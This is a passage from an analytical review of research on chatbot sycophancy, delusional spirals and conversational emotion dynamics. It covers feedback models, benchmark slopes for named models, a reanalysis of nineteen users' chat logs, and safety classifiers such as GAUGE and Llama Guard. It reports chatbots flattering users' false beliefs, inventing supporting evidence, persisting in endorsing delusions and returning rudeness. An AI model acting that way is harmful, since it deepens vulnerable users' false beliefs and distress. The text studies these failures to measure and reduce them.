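The Bayesian model moves in separate rounds and has a tipping point that is easy to miss in the simulation results. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, make such thresholds the centre of a continuous model. Its state variable is again x, the log-odds of the false view, and without noise or outside evidence it changes at the rate:

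dx/dt = a·x + r₁·(1 + e^(−x)) − r₂·(1 + e^x)

The first term is the effect of flattery. Its gain, a, is the product of how strongly the bot echoes the user's belief and how strongly she responds to flattery. As in the couples model, there is no feedback loop if either factor is zero. The other terms describe how her belief changes without the bot. She moves towards the false view at rate r₁ and towards the objective view at rate r₂, and her confidence in the false view eventually settles at r₁/(r₁ + r₂).

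If both rates equal r, the equation simplifies to:

dx/dt = a·x − 2r·sinh(x)

The function sinh(x) is close to x when x is small but grows exponentially when x is large. Near x = 0, the equation is therefore roughly dx/dt = (a − 2r)·x. If a is less than 2r, a small leaning fades, and if a is greater than 2r, it grows. For r = 0.5 the threshold is a = 1. This table gives the rate of change on either side of it:

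| Confidence in the falsehood | x | Rate with a = 0.8 | Rate with a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 62% | 0.5 | −0.12 | +0.23 |
| 73% | 1 | −0.38 | +0.32 |
| 82% | 1.5 | −0.93 | +0.12 |
| 88% | 2 | −2.03 | −0.63 |

With the weaker gain, the curve plotted against x stays below zero for all positive x, so the belief always returns to 50%. With the stronger gain, the curve rises above zero and then crosses it again at x = 1.62, or 84% confidence. The belief grows until it reaches that point and stays there. The curve is symmetrical, so there is another stable point at 84% confidence in the truth. The undecided state is still an equilibrium, but it is now unstable.

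A change in the number or stability of equilibria is called a bifurcation. This one is a pitchfork bifurcation, because a graph of the equilibria against the gain shows one line splitting into three. Just above the threshold, the two new equilibria are close to 50%, and they move apart as the gain increases.

A user who leans towards the truth, with r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.6, would settle at 40% confidence by herself. We calculate that a stable false belief can exist only if the gain exceeds about 1.68, and that it first appears at about 72% confidence. This is a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable and an unstable equilibrium appear together. A small increase in flattery can thus create a stable false belief, but she has to be pushed past the unstable equilibrium to reach it.

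The two models differ in how extreme the belief becomes. The Bayesian user never forgets evidence, so above the tipping point her confidence keeps approaching 100%. In the continuous model, her own doubts grow with her certainty and eventually balance the flattery. With r = 0.5, she would reach 99% only at a gain of about 10.8, more than ten times the threshold. Ghosh and colleagues assumed these doubts and the values of r₁ and r₂ instead of fitting them to data, so we can't yet draw conclusions about real users from the exact threshold.

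### Outside evidence

Neither main version of the model lets the user consult a doctor or a sceptical friend. In the continuous model, steady outside evidence for the truth subtracts a constant from dx/dt. With r = 0.5 and a = 1.5, subtracting 0.30 reduces a false belief only from 84% to 76%. Subtracting 0.33 makes dx/dt negative for all positive x, so the false state disappears and the belief moves to the truth, where it stays even if the evidence stops. Corrections can therefore seem to have little effect until a slight increase in their strength reverses the belief. In principle, they could also come from software that scores the conversation and intervenes, which a later section discusses.

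Outside evidence helps less if the bot selects it. When Ghosh and colleagues made the evidence lean towards the user's belief in proportion to x, this bias added to the gain. This agrees with the Bayesian result that a bot can mislead with true statements. The models differ on informed users, though. The continuous model represents them by setting their response to flattery near zero, which assumes that awareness protects them instead of testing whether it does.

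*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) puts the user in a social network. Most people in it respond to a chatbot and to each other, while a few well-connected "teachers" move steadily towards the truth and ignore everyone else. The teachers eventually pull the whole network out of the false state. This result is largely built into the model, because the teachers' log-odds change at a constant rate without limit, and their influence therefore grows until it overcomes any fixed gain.

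The loop can also become strong when many people share the same model, even if trust between each person and the model is weak. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) derives a condition under which a group and an AI model become permanently confident in a falsehood. In an example with 101 participants, this happens if people and the model discount each other's reported beliefs by less than a factor of ten.

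### Where the user starts and when she leaves

The model's results depend on its use of a single yes-or-no question and a starting belief of 50%. If the bot always flatters and invents evidence, we calculate that a user who starts with 23% confidence in the falsehood becomes certain of it only 2.6% of the time, and one who starts at 12% does so only 0.06% of the time. Such a user usually voices the true opinion, so the flattery reinforces the truth. The model explains how an undecided person becomes certain, but not how someone comes to take an outlandish idea seriously. In a real conversation, that might happen through a series of less extreme claims, each plausible given the last, which a single binary question cannot represent.

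The simulated user also never ends the conversation. Starting from 50%, she needs at least twelve rounds to reach 99%, the model's threshold for certainty, so people who stop earlier can't reach it. But that number depends on the assumed strength of each message, and three rounds would be enough if a message were nine times as likely under one answer as under the other. People may also stay longer because the bot agrees with them. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier findings that users tend to prefer sycophantic chatbots to ones that push back. In that case, the conversations with the strongest feedback loops would also last longest.

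### How strong is the flattery?

Chandra and colleagues put π at roughly 50–70% for real models, based on an earlier benchmark of medical and mathematical questions. According to Batista and Griffiths, that benchmark found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases, but changes from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 15%. Neither figure measures π exactly, but they fall on either side of 17%, the value π must exceed for the version with invented evidence to have a tipping point.

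*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured something closer to the echo part of the gain. Its prompts about 349 factual claims implied different degrees of belief without adding evidence. Other language models then estimated the confidence that each prompt and reply expressed. The score is the slope of the reply's log-odds against the user's, multiplied by 100. A slope of 0.2 means that the reply's log-odds move a fifth as far as the user's.

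In August 2026, the slope in ordinary conversation was 0.28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, 0.07 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.01 for Claude Fable 5, which is indistinguishable from zero. If echo works as the continuous model assumes, a user of GLM-5.2 would need to be only a quarter as responsive to flattery as a user of GPT-5.6 Sol to cross the same threshold. Current chatbots therefore differ too much for a single assumed level of flattery to represent them all.

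The slopes were higher when the user assigned a task instead of asking a question: 0.19 for Claude Fable 5, 0.18 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.70 for GLM-5.2. Someone who asks a chatbot to write up her theory is giving it a task, so these figures may be more relevant to her. But they all come from single replies, and the slope may change over a long conversation. Ghosh and colleagues describe a model by Paul Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral.

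The other factor in the gain is how far a person's belief moves in response to the chatbot's agreement, and no test of chatbots alone can measure it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) estimates how much the person and the chatbot influence each other, using chat logs from people who had experienced such spirals.

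## A feedback loop of delusion measured in nineteen people's chat logs

*The Dynamics of Delusion* examines 390,447 real messages between chatbots and nineteen people whose conversations had become delusional, to see whether the two sides amplified each other's false beliefs. It estimates how much each side's messages affect the other side's later messages and its own.

### What the logs contain

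*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes the same nineteen logs. Some participants answered a survey seeking people whom chatbots had harmed psychologically. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who report emotional harm from AI. The logs contain 4,761 conversations, with a median length of 14 messages and a maximum of 5,067. Two people account for almost half of the messages, and five contributed only one conversation each. Where the model is known, it was mostly GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

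About half the logs involve pseudoscientific theories, and about half involve the idea that the chatbot is sentient. One person came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another fell in love with a character while writing a screenplay with the chatbot. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not. The criterion was apparently sincere belief in something impossible or extremely implausible, so the label is not a psychiatric diagnosis. The model flagged 15.3% of the people's messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'.

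Human raters agreed with 67% of the labelling model's flags on people's messages and 75% of its flags on chatbots' messages. Of the messages that most raters considered delusional, the model found 80% of those from people and 82% of those from chatbots. But these figures come from only 20 messages from people and 20 from chatbots. The 67% is 8 out of 12, which is compatible with a true figure between about 39% and 86%.

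The 80% figure is probably too high for the full logs, because Moore and colleagues chose half of the test messages from those the model had already flagged. The raters found delusions in two of the eight user messages in the test that the model had not flagged. If the same share of all unflagged user messages were delusional, the model would miss more delusional user messages than it caught, but eight messages are too few to tell.

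### Impulses that fade

The state variable is the chance that the next message endorses a delusion, expressed in log-odds as in the previous section. Influence travels along four pathways: from the chatbot to the person, from the person to the chatbot, and from each speaker's earlier messages to that speaker's later ones. Each pathway has a running total, z, which rises with every delusional message and then decays:

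z(t) = e^(−λ)·(z(t−1) + u(t))

Here t counts the messages of the speaker whose behaviour the model predicts, and λ sets how fast influence fades. For influence from the other speaker, u(t) is the number of delusional messages that speaker has sent since the predicted speaker's last message. For self-influence, u(t) is 1 if the predicted speaker's last message was delusional and 0 if not. The person's log-odds are then:

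log-odds = α_H + β_CH·z_CH + β_HH·z_HH

The baseline, α_H, applies when there is no recent delusional message, and each β is the strength of a pathway. CH means from chatbot to human, and HH means from the human's own earlier messages. The chatbot's equation has the same form. All the running totals reset to zero at the start of each conversation.

The average baselines are −2.87 for people and −2.56 for chatbots, or chances of 5.4% and 7.2%. The average strengths and the half-lives, which count the predicted speaker's messages, are:

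| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life | Effect on the next message | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to person | 1.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Person to chatbot | 2.57 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Person to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.00 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.24 | 2.54 | 0.95 | 4.00 |

We calculated the last two columns. One delusional message adds β·e^(−λ) to the log-odds that the predicted speaker's next message is delusional, β·e^(−2λ) to the log-odds for the message after that, and so on. These effects sum to β/(e^λ − 1).

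*The Dynamics of Delusion* describes people's influence on chatbots as strong but short-lived. Before any decay, it is twice as strong as chatbots' influence on people. But the update rule applies one round of decay before influence reaches the next message, and by then the two effects are almost equal. The full effect is slightly larger from chatbot to person.

The estimate of the person's influence on the chatbot may also be very uncertain. The paper reports that the intervals for all four pathways exclude zero, but its table gives a 95% interval from −3.16 to 8.31 for this pathway. The intervals for the other strengths and the baselines are as wide as we would expect from the reported variation among nineteen people. By the same calculation, the interval for this pathway should run from about 0.9 to 4.3. The table may therefore contain an error, but the printed interval includes an average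 influence of zero.

### The chatbot's consistency with itself

The chatbot's accumulated influence on itself was the largest of the four pathways, averaging 1.08 in log-odds over all messages. People's influence on themselves averaged 0.39, the chatbot's influence on people 0.38, and people's influence on the chatbot 0.25. In about a quarter of the data, the chatbot's self-influence multiplied its odds of endorsing a delusion by at least 7.4.

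Much of this lead comes from how often the chatbots made delusional statements. Multiplying their full effect of 4.00 by their rate of 28.6% gives 1.14, close to the reported average. The same calculation for people gives 3.00 × 15.3% = 0.46. Per delusional message, the chatbots' self-influence is only about a third larger than the people's.

The influence of successive messages accumulates, so each delusional reply in a row makes another more likely. We calculate that an average chatbot's chance of making a delusional statement rises from 7% to 17% after one such reply, 29% after two in a row, 42% after three and 60% after five. These figures exclude any further influence from the user.

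The researchers compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning once set in motion. They attribute this persistence to training. A language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and a speaker who has just announced a cosmic discovery is unlikely to dismiss it in the next message. The transcript that the chatbot receives also still contains its announcement. This differs from sycophancy, since a chatbot might stop echoing its user and still persist in what it said earlier.

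### Does the chatbot affect the person?

To test for a two-way loop, the researchers compared the full model with one in which chatbots had no influence on people. The full model fitted better (likelihood-ratio χ² = 3,008, three degrees of freedom), by far more than chance would produce if the messages had no other source of dependence.

With so many messages, though, even a slight improvement is highly statistically significant. The gain in log-likelihood is half of χ², or 1,504, spread over 180,921 messages from people, so on average the full model assigns each observed label a probability only about 0.8% higher in relative terms. By the model's estimate, one delusional reply from the chatbot raises the person's chance of endorsing a delusion in the next message from a baseline of 5.4% to 8.8%.

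This is evidence of Granger causality, meaning that one series helps predict another beyond what the second series' own past predicts. It does not show that changing the first would change the second. A falling barometer reading helps predict rain, but moving the needle doesn't cause rain. The researchers acknowledge that unmeasured factors could explain their estimates.

The most obvious such factor is the topic. The model gives each person one baseline for all conversations, whether they are about a theory of consciousness or a recipe. Suppose that half of someone's messages are in chats about physics, and that no message influences any other. In the physics chats, 30% of the person's messages and 55% of the chatbot's are delusional. In the other chats, both figures are 1%. The person's next message would still be delusional 29% of the time after a delusional chatbot message, compared with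 10% after an ordinary one, because nearly all of the chatbot's delusional messages are in the physics chats.

The model also includes the person's own earlier messages, which also indicate the topic. But if only 30% of them carry a delusional label even in the physics chats, they indicate it unreliably, and the chatbot's messages add information. The same problem affected Hamaker and colleagues' analysis of couples' pooled conversations.

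Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, while the user was less than half as likely as usual to make delusional statements. This suggests that romantic chats and chats about grand theories are partly separate, so a single baseline per person cannot fit both. A simple check would be to give each conversation its own baseline, although short conversations would make it imprecise.

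The labels could create apparent influence as well. Gemini labeled each message using the three messages before it as context. If a user replied "Yes, exactly" to a chatbot's claim that the user had telepathic powers, the label for that reply depended on what the chatbot had said. Context helps with interpreting short replies, but it can also make Gemini more likely to flag ambiguous messages that follow a delusional one. The resulting dependence would be strongest over one or two messages, which is also where the estimated influence between the two speakers is concentrated.

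A chatbot that merely echoes its user could also appear to influence them. Suppose a user firmly believes a theory but mostly writes things like "go on", while the chatbot spells the theory out. The chatbot's messages would then be a better record of the user's beliefs than the user's own messages. They would help predict when the user next states the theory, even if the chatbot had no effect on the user's belief.

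### Whether the loop runs away

*The Dynamics of Delusion* interprets its results as evidence of positive feedback between people and chatbots. As in the couples model, positive feedback leads to escalation only if it is strong enough. The paper does not calculate whether the fitted loop is strong enough, so we calculated this from its published estimates.

Suppose that the person and the chatbot take turns sending one message each, and that steady shares of their messages, h and c, are delusional. Each pathway then contributes its full effect multiplied by the share of delusional messages from its source. The two shares have to satisfy:

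h = L(−2.87 + 0.92·c + 3.00·h)

c = L(−2.56 + 0.76·h + 4.00·c)

The function L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) converts log-odds into a probability. One way to solve the equations is to guess both shares, put them into the right-hand sides, and repeat with the results. Starting from 50% each, this gives 29% for the person and 45% for the chatbot, then 17% and 37%, and settles at 7% and 11%. Putting these final shares back into the person's equation gives log-odds of −2.87 + 0.92 × 0.114 + 3.00 × 0.073 = −2.55, which corresponds to 7%. Every other starting point leads to the same solution, so with average values the conversation has one equilibrium and does not escalate.

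The stability condition for couples can be used to measure how far the exchange is from escalating. Near this equilibrium, a lasting rise of one percentage point in the chatbot's share directly raises the person's share by 0.06 points, and the same rise in the person's share raises the chatbot's by 0.08. The product of these slopes is about 0.005. Self-influence, which replaces inertia in the condition, is 0.20 for the person and 0.40 for the chatbot, so the limit is roughly 0.80 × 0.60, or about 0.47. The product would have to be about a hundred times as large for the two speakers to drive each other upward from this level.

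The chatbot's influence on itself is much closer to a threshold. The curve of L has a maximum slope of one quarter, so a speaker's self-influence can sustain two different stable levels only if its full effect is above 4. The average chatbot is almost exactly at 4.00. The paper also estimates how much the values vary among the nineteen logs, and a change of one standard deviation has a large effect:

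| Values used | Stable shares, person and chatbot | Dividing line for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| All at their averages | 7% and 11% | none |
| Chatbot's self-influence one standard deviation higher (β = 1.63) | 8% and 16%, or 19% and 92% | 38% |
| Chatbot's baseline one standard deviation higher (α = −1.78) | 17% and 85% | none |
| Averages, but no influence from chatbot to person | 6% and 11% | none |

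In the second row, the conversation has two stable states. If fewer than about 38% of the chatbot's recent messages are delusional, the share tends to fall back to 16%. If more are, it tends to climb to 92%. With the other values at their averages, we find two stable states when the strength of self-influence is between about 1.46 and 1.74. Above 1.74, only the high state remains.

In the fitted model, this escalation comes mainly from the chatbot repeating itself, rather than from the mutual reinforcement of a *folie à deux*. If we remove the chatbot's influence on the person from the second row, the chatbot still has two stable levels, at about 15% and 90%. A safeguard that only made the user more sceptical would therefore leave the chatbot's repetition almost unchanged.

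In the third row, a chatbot with average self-influence but a higher baseline also makes delusional statements most of the time, even though there is no threshold between two states. A high rate of delusional statements in a log is therefore not enough to show that the conversation crossed a threshold.

These calculations use steady averages, but each message in the model is either delusional or not. A message's influence fades within a few turns, so chance can easily move a conversation across the dividing line. In the second row, two consecutive delusional replies are enough to move the chatbot from the low state past that line, and we estimate that such a pair should occur about once in every 18 chatbot messages. Returning from the high state takes about four consecutive ordinary replies, a run that should begin roughly once in every 240. The low state would therefore be brief, while the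 high state could last longer than most conversations.

Averaging also leaves out how the values combine in particular people. A person with a high baseline and strong self-influence can behave very differently from the average, and random runs of delusional messages raise the rates further. These effects are probably part of why the calculated shares of 7% and 11% are well below the 15.3% and 28.6% in the logs. A typical conversation is also too short to settle, since the median is only 14 messages.

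The equilibrium is less sensitive to the doubtful estimate of the person's influence on the chatbot. Even at 8.31, the top of the estimate's printed interval, the model still has only one stable state, in which the chatbot's share is 14%. But if the topic accounts for part of the chatbot's apparent self-influence, the true self-influence is further from the threshold than the value in the table.

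### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

The model cannot represent a correction. If the chatbot says "I don't think this theory is right", the message counts as zero, just as a message containing a recipe would. With positive strengths, delusional messages can only push the rate up, and it comes down only as their influence fades. A firm contradiction might speed up that decline, do nothing, or lead the person to defend the belief more strongly, but we can't determine which from the fitted values.

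The label also doesn't measure conviction. Someone who mentions a theory in every message but privately doubts it would score higher than someone who is certain of it and mentions it once. *The Dynamics of Delusion* cites a finding that 11% of healthy adults scored above the average inpatient with psychosis on a measure of delusional ideas. The patients differed from the healthy adults in their preoccupation with the ideas, their conviction and their distress. The chat logs provide more information about preoccupation than about conviction or distress.

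The model also restarts the influence at each new conversation, which is unrealistic for some participants. One repeatedly pasted a ritual message into new chats to bring back the chatbot's personality, and so carried the influence over from earlier chats.

Another distortion comes from ChatGPT's option to regenerate a reply. Exported logs contain the alternative replies as branches, and Moore and colleagues had to keep only one for analysis. If a person discarded sceptical replies until the chatbot agreed, the remaining log would show a consistently delusional chatbot. The analysis would then attribute to the chatbot a pattern that came partly from the person's selection.

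### Whether the delusion would have run its course

Delusions about technology are much older than chatbots. As Moore and colleagues note, a 1919 psychoanalytic paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes more recent patients who felt that social media platforms or smartphones were reading their thoughts. In these cases, the technology may provide the subject of a delusion without causing it. On this view, a person who becomes convinced that a chatbot is sentient might have developed another delusion if they had never used the chatbot, and might have kept the belief even if the chatbot had disagreed.

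The psychiatrist John Torous compares AI with radio and television in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). He and his colleagues distinguish four roles AI can play in a patient's delusions: catalyst, amplifier, co-author and object. A television can be the object of a delusion, but it does not answer the viewer, so the two cannot escalate together. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) argue that chatbots differ from older technologies because their endless, personalised replies may help construct the delusion. They propose this as a framework for further research.

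Medical records partly support the sceptical view. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports a study of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers found 28 patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases but rarely set off new ones, and in 21% it was the object of the delusion. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no record of using generative AI, so such delusions can arise without a chatbot.

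However, a feedback loop would also have "worsened existing symptoms" in someone who was already becoming ill. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those with delusions about AI but no recorded use. Perhaps chatbots are most harmful early in an illness, when people are looking for an explanation of strange experiences. Alternatively, younger patients may both use chatbots more and be more likely to be in a first episode. The study covered a single medical centre and used a rating system that had not been clinically validated.

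Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. If cases had occurred at a constant rate, about 16 would have come after the release. The excess fits the idea that a more sycophantic model did more harm, but chatbot use was also growing quickly.

Causation may also run in both directions. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* considers it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads someone to use a chatbot intensively, and that this use makes the condition worse. The nineteen logs cannot show how often either happens. Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion, so they have no comparison group of people who raised similar ideas with a chatbot and later lost interest. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through such spirals, but they cannot know what would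 have happened to them without the chatbot.

### Testing parts of the loop separately

The researchers rightly say that trying to induce delusions in an experiment would be unethical. But the transcript-editing test suggested earlier for a chatbot's influence function would cover both pathways that end at the chatbot, without exposing anyone to harm. Rewriting only the chatbot's delusional replies as sober ones would isolate its influence on itself, and rewriting only the user's messages would isolate the user's influence on the chatbot.

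Such a test would also show how well a chatbot recovers from its own mistakes. *The Dynamics of Delusion* recommends evaluating this ability, because most current tests focus on how a chatbot responds to a delusional user. A model could do well on those tests and still be unable to back out of a delusion it had already endorsed.

A developer could test the chatbot's influence on the person by comparing safeguards that it already considers safe. For example, it could randomly vary whether the chatbot expresses doubt when an implausible claim first comes up or only after the user has repeated it. If early doubt made people less likely to return to the claim in later conversations, that would be direct evidence that the chatbot's replies affect how the belief develops.

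## How distress rises and falls across a conversation

The labels in the nineteen chat logs don't show whether a person who endorses a delusion is frightened, elated or calm. Other researchers have tracked emotion itself, in students using an AI tutor, people texting a crisis line and users insulting a chatbot. Their state variable is a score for how upset each message sounds.

### From scores to a transition table

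Researchers often rate a message's valence (how positive or negative it is) and arousal (how agitated or calm it is), but they may instead choose a label such as "anger" or rate distress directly. Language models now do much of this scoring. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) warn that the usual sets of basic emotions merge frustration with anger and leave out what the emotion is about. A user who is furious with her landlord therefore gets the same label as one who is furious with the chatbot.

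To study change, researchers count how often each emotion follows another. Suppose that a user's messages are either distressed or calm, with these probabilities:

| Current message | Next is distressed | Next is calm |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 80% | 20% |
| Calm | 10% | 90% |

Of every 100 distressed messages, 20 are the last before a calm one, so the 100 messages form 20 spells with an average length of 5. In general, the average length of a spell is 1 divided by the probability of leaving it. Calm spells end with probability 0.1 after each message, so they last 10 messages on average.

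In the long run, moves into and out of distress balance. If D is the share of distressed messages, then 0.2·D = 0.1·(1 − D), so D is one third. For any current share D, the expected share at the next message is 0.8·D + 0.1·(1 − D), or 0.1 + 0.7·D. This is the one-variable rule with c = 0.1 and φ = 0.7.

Here φ is the difference between the rows, 80% minus 10%. If the rows were identical, φ would be zero and the next mood would not depend on the current one. Calm messages would still often follow distressed ones, because calm messages are common. A high recovery rate is therefore weak evidence that anything calms the user.

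### Students and an AI tutor

Zhang, Alghowinem and Breazeal (2025), in *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues*, analysed 16,986 messages between 261 American undergraduates and PyTutor, a programming tutor built on GPT-4o. The counts of individual emotions imply that students wrote about half of these. Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated valence from 1 to 9, and the researchers averaged the ratings. They then split the students' messages into three bands at the points that divide the ratings into thirds:

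| Current message | Next is negative | Next is neutral | Next is positive | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 49% | 22% | 29% | 2.0 messages |
| Neutral | 33% | 29% | 38% | 1.4 |
| Positive | 22% | 21% | 57% | 2.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that moods are brief, that students often rebound directly from negative to positive, and that positive moods last slightly longer but are fragile.

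The band names are misleading, though. The median valence was 5, the middle of the scale, and about three quarters of the messages scored 5 or less, so the "positive" band must begin at roughly neutral. Some of the rebounds may be shifts from a mildly annoyed message to a matter-of-fact question.

Chance also accounts for much of the pattern. In the long run, these probabilities give 34% negative, 23% neutral and 43% positive messages. If each message were drawn independently with those shares, negative spells would average 1.5 messages and positive ones 1.8, not far below the measured 2.0 and 2.3. A positive message follows a negative one 29% of the time, compared with the 43% expected by chance, so negativity carries over to the next message, but only weakly.

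The table may also overstate recovery because it counts a move only if the student writes again, so students who give up in frustration aren't counted as staying frustrated.

### How much of the rebound is noise

Labelling errors make moods look shorter than they are. Suppose that a student is in a good mood half of the time and a bad mood the other half, and keeps the same mood from one message to the next 90% of the time. The labelling model gets 15% of messages wrong at random. Two consecutive labels match if the mood stays the same and both labels are right or both are wrong, which happens 67% of the time. They also match if the mood changes and exactly one label is wrong, which adds 3%. Consecutive labels therefore match only 70% of the time, and moods that last 10 messages on average appear to last 3.3.

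Zhang and colleagues had no human labels to compare with the models' ratings, so they couldn't estimate the error rate. But comparing labels two messages apart in the existing data would give a partial check. In this example, those labels would match 58% of the time if moods changed as fast as the labels do. They would match 66% of the time if moods changed slowly and the labels were noisy, because the noise does not build up from one message to the next.

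How long distress appears to last in a conversation can depend heavily on how the messages are labelled. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EMPATH*, had a small Llama model label the same crisis counselling conversations twice. When the model labelled each message alone, the help-seeker's next message after a negative one was also negative 68% of the time. When it also had the five preceding messages, the figure was 85%, and the average run of negative messages roughly doubled, from 3.2 to 6.6.

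The longer estimate isn't necessarily right. Neighbouring messages share most of their context, which can make their labels artificially similar. The model also matched human labels less often with context (30%) than without it (37%), though Gong and colleagues say the annotators had judged the messages without context. The model had 37 emotions to choose from, and many of its errors were close to the human label. Without context, it correctly classed messages as positive, negative or neutral 84% of the time.

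Noise could therefore explain much of the students' apparent rebound, but it can't explain all of the difference between them and the crisis-line texters, who were in far worse situations.

### Calming at a crisis line

The conversations in *EMPATH* come from Crisis Text Line, an American organisation whose trained volunteers counsel people by text message. The study covers 2,478 conversations about grief with people who identified as Black. These are the probabilities for the texters' own messages in the main analysis, which used context:

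| Current message | Next is negative | Next is neutral | Next is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 84.1% | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| Neutral | 40.5% | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Positive | 32.2% | 3.4% | 64.5% |

A negative spell lasts 6.3 of the texter's messages on average, and a positive one lasts 2.8. Gong and colleagues describe calming as gradual, made up of many local shifts towards hope. A single shift can be large. On their distress scale from 0 to 1, a move from "hopeless" to "hopeful" lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.05. Recovery is still gradual because texters move back and forth, and the message after a positive one is negative almost a third of the time.

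About 91% of the conversations began with a negative message and 71% ended with a positive one. If the probabilities in the table held throughout, the share of positive messages would level off at 31%, so the probabilities must change towards the end. Texters may recover more easily as the conversation goes on, or volunteers may wait for a good moment to close it. Many people also say thank you when they leave, and the analysis counts gratitude as positive even if the person still feels terrible.

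Converting the labels to positive and negative adds another error, because it counts "self", a label that includes self-doubt, as positive. This label applies to 4.7% of texters' messages, compared with 12.6% for "hopeful".

### What simulated users get wrong

Gong and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro generate crisis conversations, either with one model writing the whole dialogue at once or with separate agents playing the texter and the volunteer. Depending on the method, distress stayed high for longer than in the real conversations or dropped more abruptly. After a negative message, a simulated texter's next message was also negative 89.4% of the time, which makes the average negative spell 9.4 messages long, compared with 6.3 in the real conversations. Distress stayed high and unresolved in 64% of the dialogues between two agents, compared with about a fifth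 of the real ones.

The method may explain part of this gap. The rule for ending the two-agent dialogues contributed to the unresolved cases. The labelling model also received ten preceding messages in the generated dialogues but only five in the real ones, and more context alone may make moods look more persistent.

Simulated clients can also recover too well. *Feel the Difference?* (2025) compares real and generated therapy sessions and reports that emotions varied more in the real ones. Recovery rates were largely similar, but simulated clients regulated their valence somewhat better than real clients. No single correction would therefore make results from simulated users apply to people.

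The choice of model for the user's role can matter far more than the treatment under test. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints*, simulated users who were upset about conflicts at work or at home. They tested a prompt that told the assistant to acknowledge feelings, avoid blame and ask questions before giving advice. Another model judged whether the user had become more hostile by the end of five turns. The table shows how often this happened when Llama-3.1-8B was the assistant, with 500 dialogues per condition:

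| Model playing the user | Ordinary prompt | Calming prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.0% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 56.4% |

Changing the simulated user shifted the escalation rate by up to 59 percentage points, while the calming prompt shifted it by at most 8. The prompt still reduced escalation in all nine combinations of user and assistant that Sun and colleagues tried, so developers can use simulations to help compare prompts, but not to predict how often real users will escalate.

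### A risk score from the model's own probabilities

*Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) presents GAUGE, a method designed with children's chatbots in mind. GAUGE uses the model's token probabilities to score the chatbot's reply instead of the user's mood. It can detect that "hopeless" was a likely choice at several points in a reply, even if the reply contains no alarming words.

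At each step of the reply, the software looks up the log-probabilities of words from an emotion dictionary. It averages them over the whole reply to get a list of numbers, z, with one entry per word. During calibration, it builds a list of weights, λ, from dialogues that people have labelled safe or harmful:

λ ← (1 − β)·λ + α·S·ẑ

Here ẑ is z scaled to length 1, and S is +1 for a harmful dialogue and −1 for a safe one. Each update moves the weights towards the patterns of harmful dialogues and away from those of safe ones. The constants α and β set the rates of learning and forgetting. The main risk score for a new reply is cos(λ, z), which increases as the reply's pattern becomes more similar to the harmful one.

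Park and colleagues call this score a shift, but it measures only the tone of one reply, because the formula uses nothing from earlier turns. Detecting a shift would require comparing successive scores, and showing that the reply upset the user would require looking at the user's next message.

On DiaSafety, a set of dialogues whose harm depends on context, the best version of GAUGE had an AUROC of 0.67. AUROC is the chance that a harmful dialogue scores higher than a safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, reached 0.59. GAUGE's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.64. But roughly 46% of the test dialogues seem to have been harmful, so flagging every dialogue would give an F1 score of about 0.63.

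The results on MinorBench, a test of requests unsuitable for children, look much better. Only 6% of 299 harmful requests got past GAUGE, compared with 97% for Llama Guard. However, this figure does not count false alarms, so a detector that blocked every request would score a perfect 0%. False alarms are a concern because, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, a sympathetic reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" may also get a high risk score.

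### Hostility in and out

In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) fed ChatGPT real disputes turn by turn and found that it increasingly answered rudeness with rudeness, often by implication rather than open insult. OpenAI told Euronews (2026) that the conversations came from GPT-4o, which is no longer available.

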